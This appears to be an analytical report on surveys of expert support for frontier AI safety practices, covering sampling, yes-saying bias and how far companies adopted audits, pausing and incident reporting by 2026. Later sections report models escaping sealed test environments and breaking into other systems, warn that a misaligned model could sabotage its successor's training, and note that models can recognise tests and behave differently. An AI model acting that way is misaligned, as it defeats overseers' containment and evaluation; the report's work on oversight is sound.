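| Practice | Lab employees | Academia and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| External red teaming | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Publishing results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 |
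| Board risk committee | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Access for independent researchers | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Information security standards | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| Internal audit independent of management | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Enterprise risk management | 0.71 | 1.24 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and for some statements only a dozen people outside the labs gave a rating. Lab employees' weaker support for registration fits their reluctance elsewhere in the survey to involve public authorities. Their support for publishing risk assessments is harder to explain by self-interest.

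For the most popular practices, respondents' sector hardly affected the scores. Excluding all lab employees would have raised the score for audits only from 1.80 to 1.82. The large share of lab employees therefore can't explain the near-unanimous support for audits, though a shared outlook across all three sectors still could.

### Asking a larger population

Researchers can invite everyone who meets a simple public criterion instead of drawing up a list by hand. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues. It paid participants and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Anyone can check who belongs to that population, and knowing the team doesn't improve a person's chance of being invited.

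A larger sample isn't necessarily more informative, however. AI Impacts describes a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that had roughly 4,250 respondents, 53% more than its own survey, but a response rate of 4%. Because the other 96% could have given any answer, the bounds on each result are 96 points apart, compared with 45 points for the 2023 practices survey, which had 51 respondents. AI Impacts also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for not being transparent about how they selected their population and for excluding a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge, because it organises a competing survey, but the low response rate is a problem regardless.

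The AI Impacts survey also can't confirm the results on developer practices, because it mainly covers the pace and consequences of AI progress. Asking a random sample of those 20,000 authors to respond to the statements on audits, red teaming and incident reporting would give a better comparison.

Such a survey would also reach more people outside the United States and Britain. In 2023, AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and gave higher median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment. This is some evidence that concern about AI extends beyond the British and American respondents who dominate the practice surveys. It doesn't show whether researchers in Asia would choose the same safeguards or trust the same auditors and governments to apply them.

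### The case for a short list

Schuett and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of their method, arguing that the field is small and that their 92 experts include many of its leading people. If so, the list is close to the whole population of interest, and the usual worries about small samples matter less. A regulator who wants to know how to inspect aircraft engines would learn more from engine inspectors than from a random sample of aerospace engineers. Similarly, most machine learning researchers have never designed a dangerous capability evaluation, and many might answer "I don't know" or guess.

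This defence works best for questions that require specialist knowledge, such as whether outsiders can test a model without access to its weights. It is weaker for what companies *should* do, which also involves weighing safety against cost, openness and speed. Specialists in AI safety have no special authority on that trade-off, and people who consider it unimportant may be more likely to enter the field. Even on technical questions, the relevant specialists may work in other fields. Someone who has audited banks or nuclear plants for 20 years may know more about how audits fail than someone who has written papers proposing AI audits.

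The defence also depends on the claim that the 92 make up a large part of the field, which researchers could test. Two teams with different backgrounds would each draw up a list without consulting the other, and the overlap would indicate how many people both had missed. Suppose that one list has 92 names, the other has 100, and 46 appear on both. The second team has then found half of the first team's experts. If it also found half of all experts, the field has about:

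92 × 100 / 46 = 200 people

With an overlap of only ten, the estimate would be 920, and the 92 would be a tenth of the field. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It would probably underestimate the number of experts, because famous people would appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither, but even a low estimate could show that a list had left out most of the field.

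## Yes-saying and one-sided wording

Even a representative group of experts can look more united than it is if the questions encourage people to agree. Acquiescence, or yes-saying, is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. All 50 statements in the 2023 practices survey recommended something, so a respondent with this habit would have looked like a firm supporter of AI safety.

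### Four reasons to agree

Respondents may have different reasons for agreeing that companies should test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A yes-sayer would also agree that companies can skip the tests. Someone who wants to give a socially desirable answer would reject that second statement so as not to seem careless. A respondent who makes little effort might tick "somewhat agree" all the way down the page, but might equally tick the neutral column or skip questions. A sincere respondent may agree because the statement is close to a truism.

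Nearly all respondents in 2023 agreed that companies should have a plan for responding to security incidents. They probably meant it, so the result is probably not a measurement error. But researchers learn little from it, because it is hard to imagine anyone arguing that a company should have no plan. They can learn more by asking about a more demanding version, such as a plan that an outside body tests every year.

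Presenting respondents with both a statement and its opposite exposes yes-saying, because a yes-sayer agrees with both. It doesn't expose social desirability bias, because someone who wants to look responsible will support testing in one version and reject skipping it in the other. To guard against social pressure, Schuett and colleagues collected respondents' names in a separate questionnaire from their answers. But people may also answer to fit their own idea of a responsible professional, which anonymity doesn't prevent.

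### What survey researchers have found

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than 100 studies have shown that some respondents agree with almost any assertion. They describe three explanations, each with some supporting evidence. The first is that some people are polite by temperament and avoid friction. The second is that some assume the researchers believe the statements and defer to them, especially if they see themselves as having lower social status. The third comes from Jon Krosnick's 1991 theory of satisficing, in which people take shortcuts to get through a questionnaire. Because people tend to look for evidence for a claim before evidence against it, those who stop early tend to agree.

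An agree/disagree question also requires an extra mental step. To respond to "I am usually happy", people must work out how often they are happy and then convert that into a level of agreement. Someone who is always happy might disagree because "usually" is too weak. An item-specific question avoids this conversion by using direct wording, such as "How often are you happy?", with answers from "never" to "always".

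Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of the public in many countries. The same people answered questions on the same subject in different formats, about an hour apart. From the correlations between answers, the researchers estimated the quality of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. Quality is the product of reliability, which is high when there is little random error, and validity, which is high when the format has little influence on the answers. For the agree/disagree statement that family doctors "usually" treat patients as equals, the averages across 14 countries were:

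0.59 × 0.68 ≈ 0.40

The item-specific version had a reliability of 0.76 and a validity of 1, so its quality was 0.76. The table gives the average results for six questions. The three questions about work come from a second experiment in ten countries, which used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true" instead of an agreement scale.

| Subject | Quality, item-specific question | Quality, statement with a fixed scale |
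|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Doctors discuss treatment with patients | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Doctors keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Variety at work | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Job security | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Risks to health or safety at work | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The item-specific questions did better on every subject except whether doctors withhold the truth, which Saris and colleagues think respondents didn't know. But yes-saying can explain only part of this advantage. In the questions on work, validity was close to 1 in both formats, and the statements did worse because the answers to them contained more random error. In the questions on doctors, the format influenced the answers, but Saris and colleagues acknowledge that habits other than yes-saying could have caused this.

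Earlier comparisons of the two formats produced mixed results. Item-specific questions have nevertheless become more common, and Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, note that the American National Election Study had recently adopted them to counter yes-saying.

A low quality score means that a question is poor at separating people with different opinions, but it doesn't show how many percentage points yes-saying adds to an agreement rate. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* addresses that problem more directly. It reports that 27 of 28 studies that asked people about false or conspiratorial claims used agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false questions. If agreeing always counts as believing the claim, yes-sayers make the belief look more common than it is. The 2023 survey had the same structure, except that agreeing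 counted as supporting a safety practice.

### Whether experts do it too

The European Social Survey's respondents were members of the public, many of whom had probably never thought about how doctors choose a treatment. Evidence about experts who judge proposals in their own field is much harder to find. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates* describes yes-saying as a trait that researchers link to personality, education and life experience, so a highly educated group may well differ from the public.

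The three explanations lead to different predictions for the 51 respondents in 2023. Deference to people of higher status seems unlikely, because the researchers invited leading figures in the field. Politeness is more plausible, since many respondents probably knew the people who invited them. Satisficing depends on how hard the questions are and how much effort people will make. Experts find such questions easier than other people do, but they are also busy, so they may make less effort.

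The median respondent took 11 minutes to complete the survey, or about 15 seconds per statement. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the 11-word statement on third-party audits takes about three seconds to read, which leaves 12 seconds to answer. The 39-word statement on publishing internal risk assessments takes about ten seconds, which leaves five. Someone with a firm opinion can answer in five seconds, but that is too little time to weigh the benefits of openness against the loss of trade secrets.

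Instead of agreeing, respondents could easily skip the optional statements or answer "I don't know", as 13 people did for enterprise risk management. A habitual yes-sayer would have agreed even without having heard of the term. Some of the 29 people who agreed may have been guessing, but many respondents were willing to admit that they had no opinion.

### Fifty statements in the same direction

In the 2023 survey, agreeing always meant favouring more caution or more openness about risk. Two statements, on open-sourcing and on capability jumps, contain the words "should not", but agreeing with them still meant favouring restraint. Both were among the five statements with the most disagreement. Experts may find a prohibition easier to reject than a recommendation, or they may have objected to these particular prohibitions because they would cost companies a lot.

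None of the statements includes a downside that respondents would have to accept. The two on publishing the results of risk assessments and of outside scrutiny come closest because they mention proprietary information, but they exempt companies from publishing anything that would "unduly" reveal it, which removes the most obvious objection. According to the staffing statement, a significant fraction of employees should work on safety "rather than capabilities". This implies that the same people can't do both, but the statement doesn't mention what the company would have to give up.

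The choice of statements also favoured agreement. The researchers drew on company practices and plans, published proposals and conversations with experts, so someone in the field had already thought each practice worth adopting or at least proposing. Ideas that nearly everyone considers useless were therefore unlikely to be included.

This selection can have a large effect on a survey's averages. Suppose that the researchers had added 50 more controversial practices, such as a cap on model size, and that an average of 40% of respondents had agreed with them. The average agreement rate for the whole list would have been:

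(85.2% + 40%) / 2 = 62.6%

The average agreement of 85.2% and the majorities for 49 of the 50 statements depend heavily on which practices the researchers included. A different list could have changed both results even if nobody changed their mind about the original practices. The 98% agreement on third-party audits depends much less on the list. The other statements could affect it only by changing how people answered, for example if respondents got used to agreeing after a long run of proposals they liked.

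### How many yes-sayers there could have been

A simple model puts a limit on how much yes-saying could have distorted the 2023 results. Suppose that a fixed share of respondents agrees with every statement and that everyone else answers sincerely. Then:

observed agreement = share of yes-sayers + (1 − share of yes-sayers) × agreement among the rest

Solving for the last term gives:

agreement among the rest = (observed agreement − share of yes-sayers) / (1 − share of yes-sayers)

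Only 16 of 38 people agreed that companies should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. Every yes-sayer who rated that statement must have been among those 16, so yes-sayers can't have made up more than 42% of the group. For pre-deployment risk assessments, which 50 of 51 people supported, the highest possible share gives:

(98% − 42%) / (1 − 42%) ≈ 97%

Even if two in five respondents had agreed with everything, nearly all the others would still have supported risk assessments, third-party audits and red teaming, which all had the same agreement rate. Support for less popular practices would fall much more. For example, support for registering large training runs with a state actor would drop from 78% of all respondents to 63% of the others.

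The ceiling of 42% comes from an optional statement that 13 people skipped. If those 13 were unusually inclined to agree, the share of yes-sayers in the full sample could be higher. A more cautious calculation uses only the statements that everyone had to answer. The least popular of these, enterprise risk management, had 29 supporters, so at most 29 of the 51 people were yes-sayers. The table shows what remains after removing either 21 people (about 42% of 51) or 29.

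| Practice | Published agreement | Without 21 yes-sayers | Without 29 yes-sayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 50 of 51 (98%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Staged deployment | 47 of 51 (92%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Registration of large training runs | 40 of 51 (78%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 37 of 51 (73%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
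| Enterprise risk management | 29 of 51 (57%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |

If 42% of respondents were yes-sayers, excluding them would lower the average agreement rate across the 50 statements from 85% to about 74%, and 45 statements would still have majority support. This is the worst case, because it assumes that nobody who agreed with the least popular statement meant it. The survey data are public, so anyone with access to each person's answers could count the respondents who agreed with everything they rated and replace the 42% with a better upper limit.

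Yes-saying can explain even less of the strong agreement. Only four of the 38 people strongly agreed that companies should notify other labs, so at most 11% could have strongly agreed with every statement. Removing that share lowers strong agreement on third-party audits only from 84% to 82%.

The model's main weakness is the assumption that yes-saying is equally common for every statement. People may be more inclined to agree without thinking when a statement is vague and their profession approves of it. "Companies should commission audits" sounds responsible and is easy to accept, whereas "companies should notify other labs" might prompt people to consider what competition law allows. In that case, the 42% agreement on notification is not an upper bound on yes-saying about audits.

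Only one of the 51 respondents did not agree with pre-deployment risk assessments. If just half of the sincere respondents supported them, there could have been only two sincere respondents, and the other 49 would have been yes-sayers on that statement. It is more likely that many people had a weak opinion and the wording nudged them from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree".

To allow for this nudge toward agreement, a reader can count only the people who strongly agreed. Support for audits is then still 84%, but support for staged deployment drops from 92% to 49%, and support for avoiding hype about AGI drops from 86% to 33%. By this standard, 28 of the 50 practices had majority support. This is too strict for the many people who chose "somewhat agree" because it matched their view. It may be too lenient for others, since some people habitually choose the ends of a scale.

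### Statements that experts rejected

The thresholds survey provides a second test because it included statements that most experts could be expected to reject. On average, experts opposed having thresholds set solely by companies (a mean of −1.43), solely by governments (−0.42), or by companies alone for now and governments later (−1.03). Habitual yes-sayers would have agreed with all three.

The mean for leaving thresholds to companies also puts a ceiling on yes-saying. The ceiling is highest if everyone who agreed did so only somewhat (+1) and everyone else strongly disagreed (−2). If *y* is the share who agreed:

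*y* × 1 + (1 − *y*) × (−2) = −1.43

*y* = 0.57 / 3 = 0.19

So at most 19% of the people who rated this statement could have agreed with it, and no more than that could be yes-sayers who agree with everything. In the 2024 mitigations survey, only 16% of respondents agreed that unlearning would reduce risks to democratic processes, which also suggests that yes-sayers are a small share. If they made up 19% of the 2023 sample, agreement among the rest would be about 98% for risk assessments and 73% for registering training runs. Different people took part in these surveys, so the 19% figure is only a rough guide to 2023.

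Two statements were near opposites, with one proposing a single compute threshold and the other at least two. If everyone wanted compute thresholds and answered consistently, people who agreed with one statement would disagree with the other, and the two means would add up to about zero. Yes-saying would push the sum above zero. The actual sum was −0.53 + 0.24 = −0.29, which shows no sign of yes-saying. However, people who opposed compute thresholds altogether could have rejected both statements, which could have hidden some yes-saying by others.

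These results make habitual yes-saying an unlikely explanation for high agreement among experts, with two reservations. Of the 166 people who started the survey, about 127 rated the statements on who should set thresholds, so those who wanted to finish quickly may already have left. The results also don't rule out social desirability bias, because an expert who wants to seem responsible would reject letting companies set their own limits.

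Other answers suggest that experts were willing to oppose proposals that sound safe. In the thresholds survey, experts were neutral on average about a strict ban on deploying systems that exceed a risk threshold. Someone who always chose the most cautious-sounding answer would have supported the ban.

### Questions that would settle the matter

The most direct test of yes-saying is a split sample, in which researchers would randomly divide the experts into two groups. One group would rate the statement that companies should commission a third-party audit before deploying a powerful model. The other would rate the statement that companies should be free to deploy one without such an audit. Without yes-saying, the share who agree with the first statement should equal the share who disagree with the second.

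Suppose that 90% agree with the first statement and 80% disagree with the second. In the simple model, the ten-point gap is the share of yes-sayers, and sincere support for audits is 80/90, or 89%. But with only 51 respondents, the margin of error on that gap would be about 19 points. A sample the size of the thresholds survey would reduce it to about 11 points. Researchers would therefore need to reverse many statements and combine the results, or recruit a much larger panel.

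The reversed version also has to be an exact opposite. In Saris and colleagues' experiment on doctors, one group saw statements with the word "usually" and another saw statements with "rarely". A person who thought doctors discuss treatment about half the time could reasonably disagree with both. On two of the three subjects, the "rarely" statements also had much lower quality, at about 0.2 compared with about 0.4. Reversing half a questionnaire can reveal yes-saying but also make the answers less accurate.

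Item-specific questions avoid the word "agree". Researchers could ask, "Before which releases should a company commission an outside audit?" and offer answers such as none, only the company's most capable models, all new models, or all new models and significant updates. Respondents can't simply say yes, and the results would show how much auditing they want. The researchers would have to write a separate set of answers for each practice, which takes more work than using one scale 50 times.

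Stating a practice's drawbacks in the question would help distinguish firm support from approval in principle. For example, researchers could randomly assign experts to be told that an audit delays release by two weeks, three months or a year. If support stayed at 95% for a three-month delay but fell to 60% for a year, a regulator would know roughly when experts think the delay becomes too long. Most respondents would not bear the delay themselves, so they might still accept a longer one than a company would.

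In a paired comparison, experts choose which of two practices a company should adopt first. This prevents them from endorsing everything, as did the 2024 survey's lists of ten. Comparing all 50 practices from the 2023 survey would require 1,225 pairs, but comparing ten would require only 45. If each of 51 respondents judged 15 of those 45 pairs, each pair would receive 17 answers. The results would rank the practices but wouldn't show whether even the top-ranked practice is worth adopting, so researchers should also offer "neither" as an answer.

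A budget question can measure how much more an expert values some practices than others. Each expert might divide $100 million among audits, information security, red teaming and other practices. Someone who strongly agreed with all of them in 2023 might give $60 million to security and $2 million to audits. The researchers would need to state what each practice costs, because an expert might give audits a small sum only because they are cheap. Budgets also work poorly for some practices, such as notifying a government, which costs almost nothing, and pausing development, which mainly means losing time and income.

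## From agreement to adoption and proof of effect

The 2023 agreement scores did not predict which practices developers would adopt first or most widely. By early December 2026, developers had had more than three and a half years to adopt the practices, and their record on audits, pausing, security, incident reporting and internal deployment did not follow the order of the scores.

### Third-party audits

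When the 2023 survey went out, Schuett and colleagues found no public plan like OpenAI's for outside audits at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without letting evaluators update the results.

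Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for something more demanding. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using non-public information. By this definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist. They propose four levels of assurance:

- At the first level, the peak of practice at the time, auditors rely heavily on information from the company.
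- At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole.
- The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Companies moved faster in autumn 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

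According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began receiving such access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

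METR's arrangement seems closer to the second level of assurance than to the first. The consultancy Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to call independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

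On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The other signatories have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones it lists don't include a minimum level of access, so a company could apparently meet the deadline with an auditor who sees far less than METR does. Companies have begun to adopt audits, but only recently, voluntarily and unevenly, even though 50 of 51 experts endorsed them in 2023.

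### Pausing

Support for pausing when a company detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities was almost as broad, at 47 of 51. Several companies later set their own red lines for stopping development. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned theirs, according to the South Korean newspaper article *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026). WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the evaluators as calling this "moving the goalposts".

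Stuart Russell, one of the respondents in 2023, told the press that companies were retreating from promises to release new systems only with sufficient safeguards. The institute fears that each retreat pressures other companies to lower their standards.

This evidence covers what companies have committed to, which can differ from what they do. A company can halt a training run without having a written red line, or set a strict one and never reach it. But the 2023 statement was about pausing under a particular condition, and a red line defines that condition before the company has money and a release date at stake. Without a red line, managers decide what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" when stopping is most expensive.

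### Security and incident reporting

Written policies and rules cover security better than other AI risks. Brundage and colleagues compared how company policies, state laws in California and New York, and the EU's Code of Practice cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Only information security was fully covered by all three.

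Policies and laws show what companies intend or are required to do, but outsiders have seldom checked what companies actually do. As of December 2025, third-party assessments focused on models, with comparatively little coverage of companies' wider controls or safety culture. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), signatories to the accord are to publish a timetable for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards in place a month later.

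The 2026 incidents also exposed a weakness that most of the 2023 security statements did not address. Those statements mainly dealt with threats from spies, hackers and disloyal staff, whereas the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models getting out. Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments that the company had believed were sealed. One 2023 statement did recommend containing models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for instance by cutting them off from networks, but its mean was 1.3, well below those for audits and red teaming.

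Incident reporting scored 1.72 in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their incidents public. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, documented OpenAI's incident, and METR later investigated Anthropic's. Making the incidents public goes further in one respect than the 2023 statement, which called only for reports to governments and other developers. But the statement also covered near misses, and nobody outside the companies can count the ones they don't disclose.

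Brundage and colleagues draw two lessons from aviation: near misses often give warning of later failures, and people report them reliably only if they have independence and protection from retaliation. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals could discourage reporting, whichever account is correct.

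### Internal deployment

In 2023, experts gave a mean agreement score of only 0.97 to the statement that companies should treat their own use of a model much like a release to customers. By 2026, this idea had become one of the main arguments for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could act against its developer, or corrupt the training of its successor, long before release.

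Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it would gain from wider access, but its point about timing doesn't depend on its motives. A test before release cannot prevent harm that happens before the test. The 2023 statements on third-party audits and red teaming both specified "before deploying", so companies could have followed both fully and still had the incident. Following the statement on internal deployment might not have prevented it either, because a company may not consider a test to be a deployment.

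*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous systems almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### An independent scorecard

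Company announcements are a poor basis for comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is an attempt at an outside assessment, in which a panel of experts graded nine developers. The table combines domain grades from the institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), with the overall grades for the four highest-ranked companies.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
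|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Overall, including two other domains | C+ | C | C | D+ |

The three leading companies did better at publishing information than at preparing for catastrophe. Differences between companies were as large as differences between domains, so a statement like "the industry has adopted safety frameworks" describes Anthropic much better than it describes the lowest-ranked companies, two of which got an F.

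The index can't show the adoption rate of each practice in the surveys. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the grades combine 37 indicators and do not certify that any product is safe. A company could commission excellent audits and still get a poor grade because it scored badly on other indicators.

Some low grades may also reflect missing information. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the seven graders relied on public data and information from the companies, but Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral objected that the criteria did not suit companies that let users download their models. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), named limited disclosure as one reason for the gap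 between leading and lagging companies.

### Whether agreement predicted conduct

| Practice | Mean in 2023 | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 1.80 | Voluntary, with deep access for METR at Anthropic and more limited arrangements elsewhere |
| Incident reporting | 1.72 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents; the number of unreported near misses is unknown |
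| Pausing at dangerous capabilities | 1.61 | Four leading companies weakened or dropped earlier red lines |
| Security | 1.31–1.74, depending on the statement | Covered by company policies and by law, with little outside checking |
| Treating internal deployment like release | 0.97 | A subject of embedded evaluation and proposed legislation after the incidents |

Surprisingly, some of the least popular practices from the 2023 survey have since been at least partly adopted. Letting other labs scrutinise a model scored 0.72, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have since assessed the safety of each other's systems, although the survey's statement was more demanding because it specified scrutiny before deployment. Notifying a state actor before deployment scored 0.90. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have since tested models before release, which they could hardly have done without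 being notified. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration's approach already amounts to requiring approval before advanced models are released.

In the three years after the 2023 ranking, commitments to pause were less firm, and governments or rivals were more involved, than a company would have predicted from the ranking.

These cases don't prove that the scores have no predictive value, because they are a handful of practices that became newsworthy, and "adoption" means something different for each. A fair test would cover all 50 practices. People who had not seen the survey's results would rate how fully each company followed each practice in 2023 and in 2026, and researchers would check whether adoption had increased more for the practices with high scores. They would need the 2023 ratings because some practices, such as red teaming, were already common when the experts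 endorsed them.

### Why companies don't do what experts endorse

Competition can stop a company from adopting a practice that its own leaders favour. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only the careful developers accept audits, they take on a burden that the others avoid. Participants in the 2023 workshop also named liability as an obstacle, because a risk that a company identifies and discloses could become evidence in a lawsuit against it.

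This explanation fits pausing best, since a company that pauses alone bears all the losses while everyone shares the benefit. It may also explain why six companies would accept an auditor together after years in which few did so alone. But the accord is voluntary, so a signatory that expects its rivals to ignore the deadlines has little reason to meet them.

Disagreement over details is easier to see with audits, where each side can sincerely endorse "third-party audits" while rejecting the other's version. Hardly anyone in the negotiations of autumn 2026 opposed outside evaluation itself, but the parties argued over who could publish what. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over publication for fear of leaking trade secrets, and METR asked for private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Who should do the auditing is also disputed.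 The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models, whereas two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave testing to independent organisations.

The third explanation is that the people who answered the surveys don't run the companies. Schuett and colleagues noted that respondents did not represent their employers. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who strongly agrees that the company should pause cannot order a pause. The dismissals at OpenAI may reflect a similar divide between staff and management over contact with evaluators, but the facts are contested. This explanation works less well for audits, because by September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also publicly endorsed them.

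These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence could separate them, although all three obstacles may affect the same practice. If competition is the obstacle, companies should adopt a practice soon after a law binds all of them. If details are the obstacle, companies should adopt versions so different that the common name means little. If division within companies is the obstacle, an anonymous survey should find that managers support the practice less than researchers at the same company do.

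### From surveys to rules

Schuett and colleagues addressed their findings to the companies, the White House, the British government, the negotiators of the EU's AI Act and several standards bodies. They pointed out, for instance, that the draft Act's article on risk management did not explicitly mention chief risk officers, board risk committees or internal audit functions.

Some later rules and pledges resemble the survey's list. Under the 2026 accord, companies are to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and have an independent board committee review compliance. All three have close counterparts among the 50 statements, but the similarity does not show that anyone who drafted the accord had read the survey.

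The resemblance has at least two other explanations. The researchers took some of the survey's statements from company plans, and the accord may draw on the same plans. The accord also had more immediate causes, as it came within weeks of Amodei's pledge and within months of the Hugging Face incident.

A citation in a draft law or its explanatory notes would be better evidence of a survey's influence, but it would not be conclusive, because officials may cite a survey to support a provision they have already chosen. The most convincing evidence would be a provision that its drafters changed after seeing the results, with a record of their reasons.

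### Whether agreement is evidence that a practice works

Even if companies had adopted everything on the list, it would remain unclear how much safer they had become. People who cite expert agreement as evidence of effectiveness are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The experts know how the practice would affect the risk.
2. They reach their judgements largely independently of one another.
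3. They have seen how similar practices turned out and corrected their views accordingly.

If all three hold, the experts would be unlikely to agree on a practice that doesn't work.

The first premise is partly true, since many respondents knew how companies train and release models, and some had run the evaluations they endorsed. But the effect of an audit also depends on how organisations behave under pressure, which engineers and auditors in other industries have studied for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers and researchers have made comparatively little use of this work, and that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it.

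In established risk management frameworks, an organisation decides which risks are acceptable before analysing them. Experts who endorse pausing at "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities have agreed on a response without agreeing on which risks are acceptable.

The second premise is weaker. The experts read the same papers and often work together. Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung helped run the 2023 survey and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Robert Trager answered the survey and co-wrote both that paper and *Open Problems*. *Open Problems* has 29 authors, including four others who worked on the auditing paper. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and co-authors don't necessarily endorse everything in a long paper. But when these surveys and papers all favour audits, they should not count as separate confirmations.

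A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* experts provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nobody knows the correlation among the 51 respondents. If it were 0.2, the result would be:

51 / (1 + 50 × 0.2) = 51/11 ≈ 4.6

At that correlation, even a thousand experts would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

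The third premise fails most clearly for 2023, when there were almost no outcomes to learn from. Brundage and colleagues report that since then, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems before several releases, and the developers have fixed them. These cases show that outside testing can detect real flaws and that companies sometimes act on the results, but they don't show how much harm the fixes prevented or how many flaws the testers missed.

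Researchers could estimate how many flaws auditors miss by planting some. Suppose a company hides 20 flaws in a model and the auditors find 12 of them, or 60%, along with nine that nobody planted. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the model had about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real flaws, and the auditors missed about six. Real flaws are probably harder to find, so the true number could well be higher.

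An evaluation that worked on an earlier model could also give false reassurance about a later one that recognises the test. Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently when tested, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

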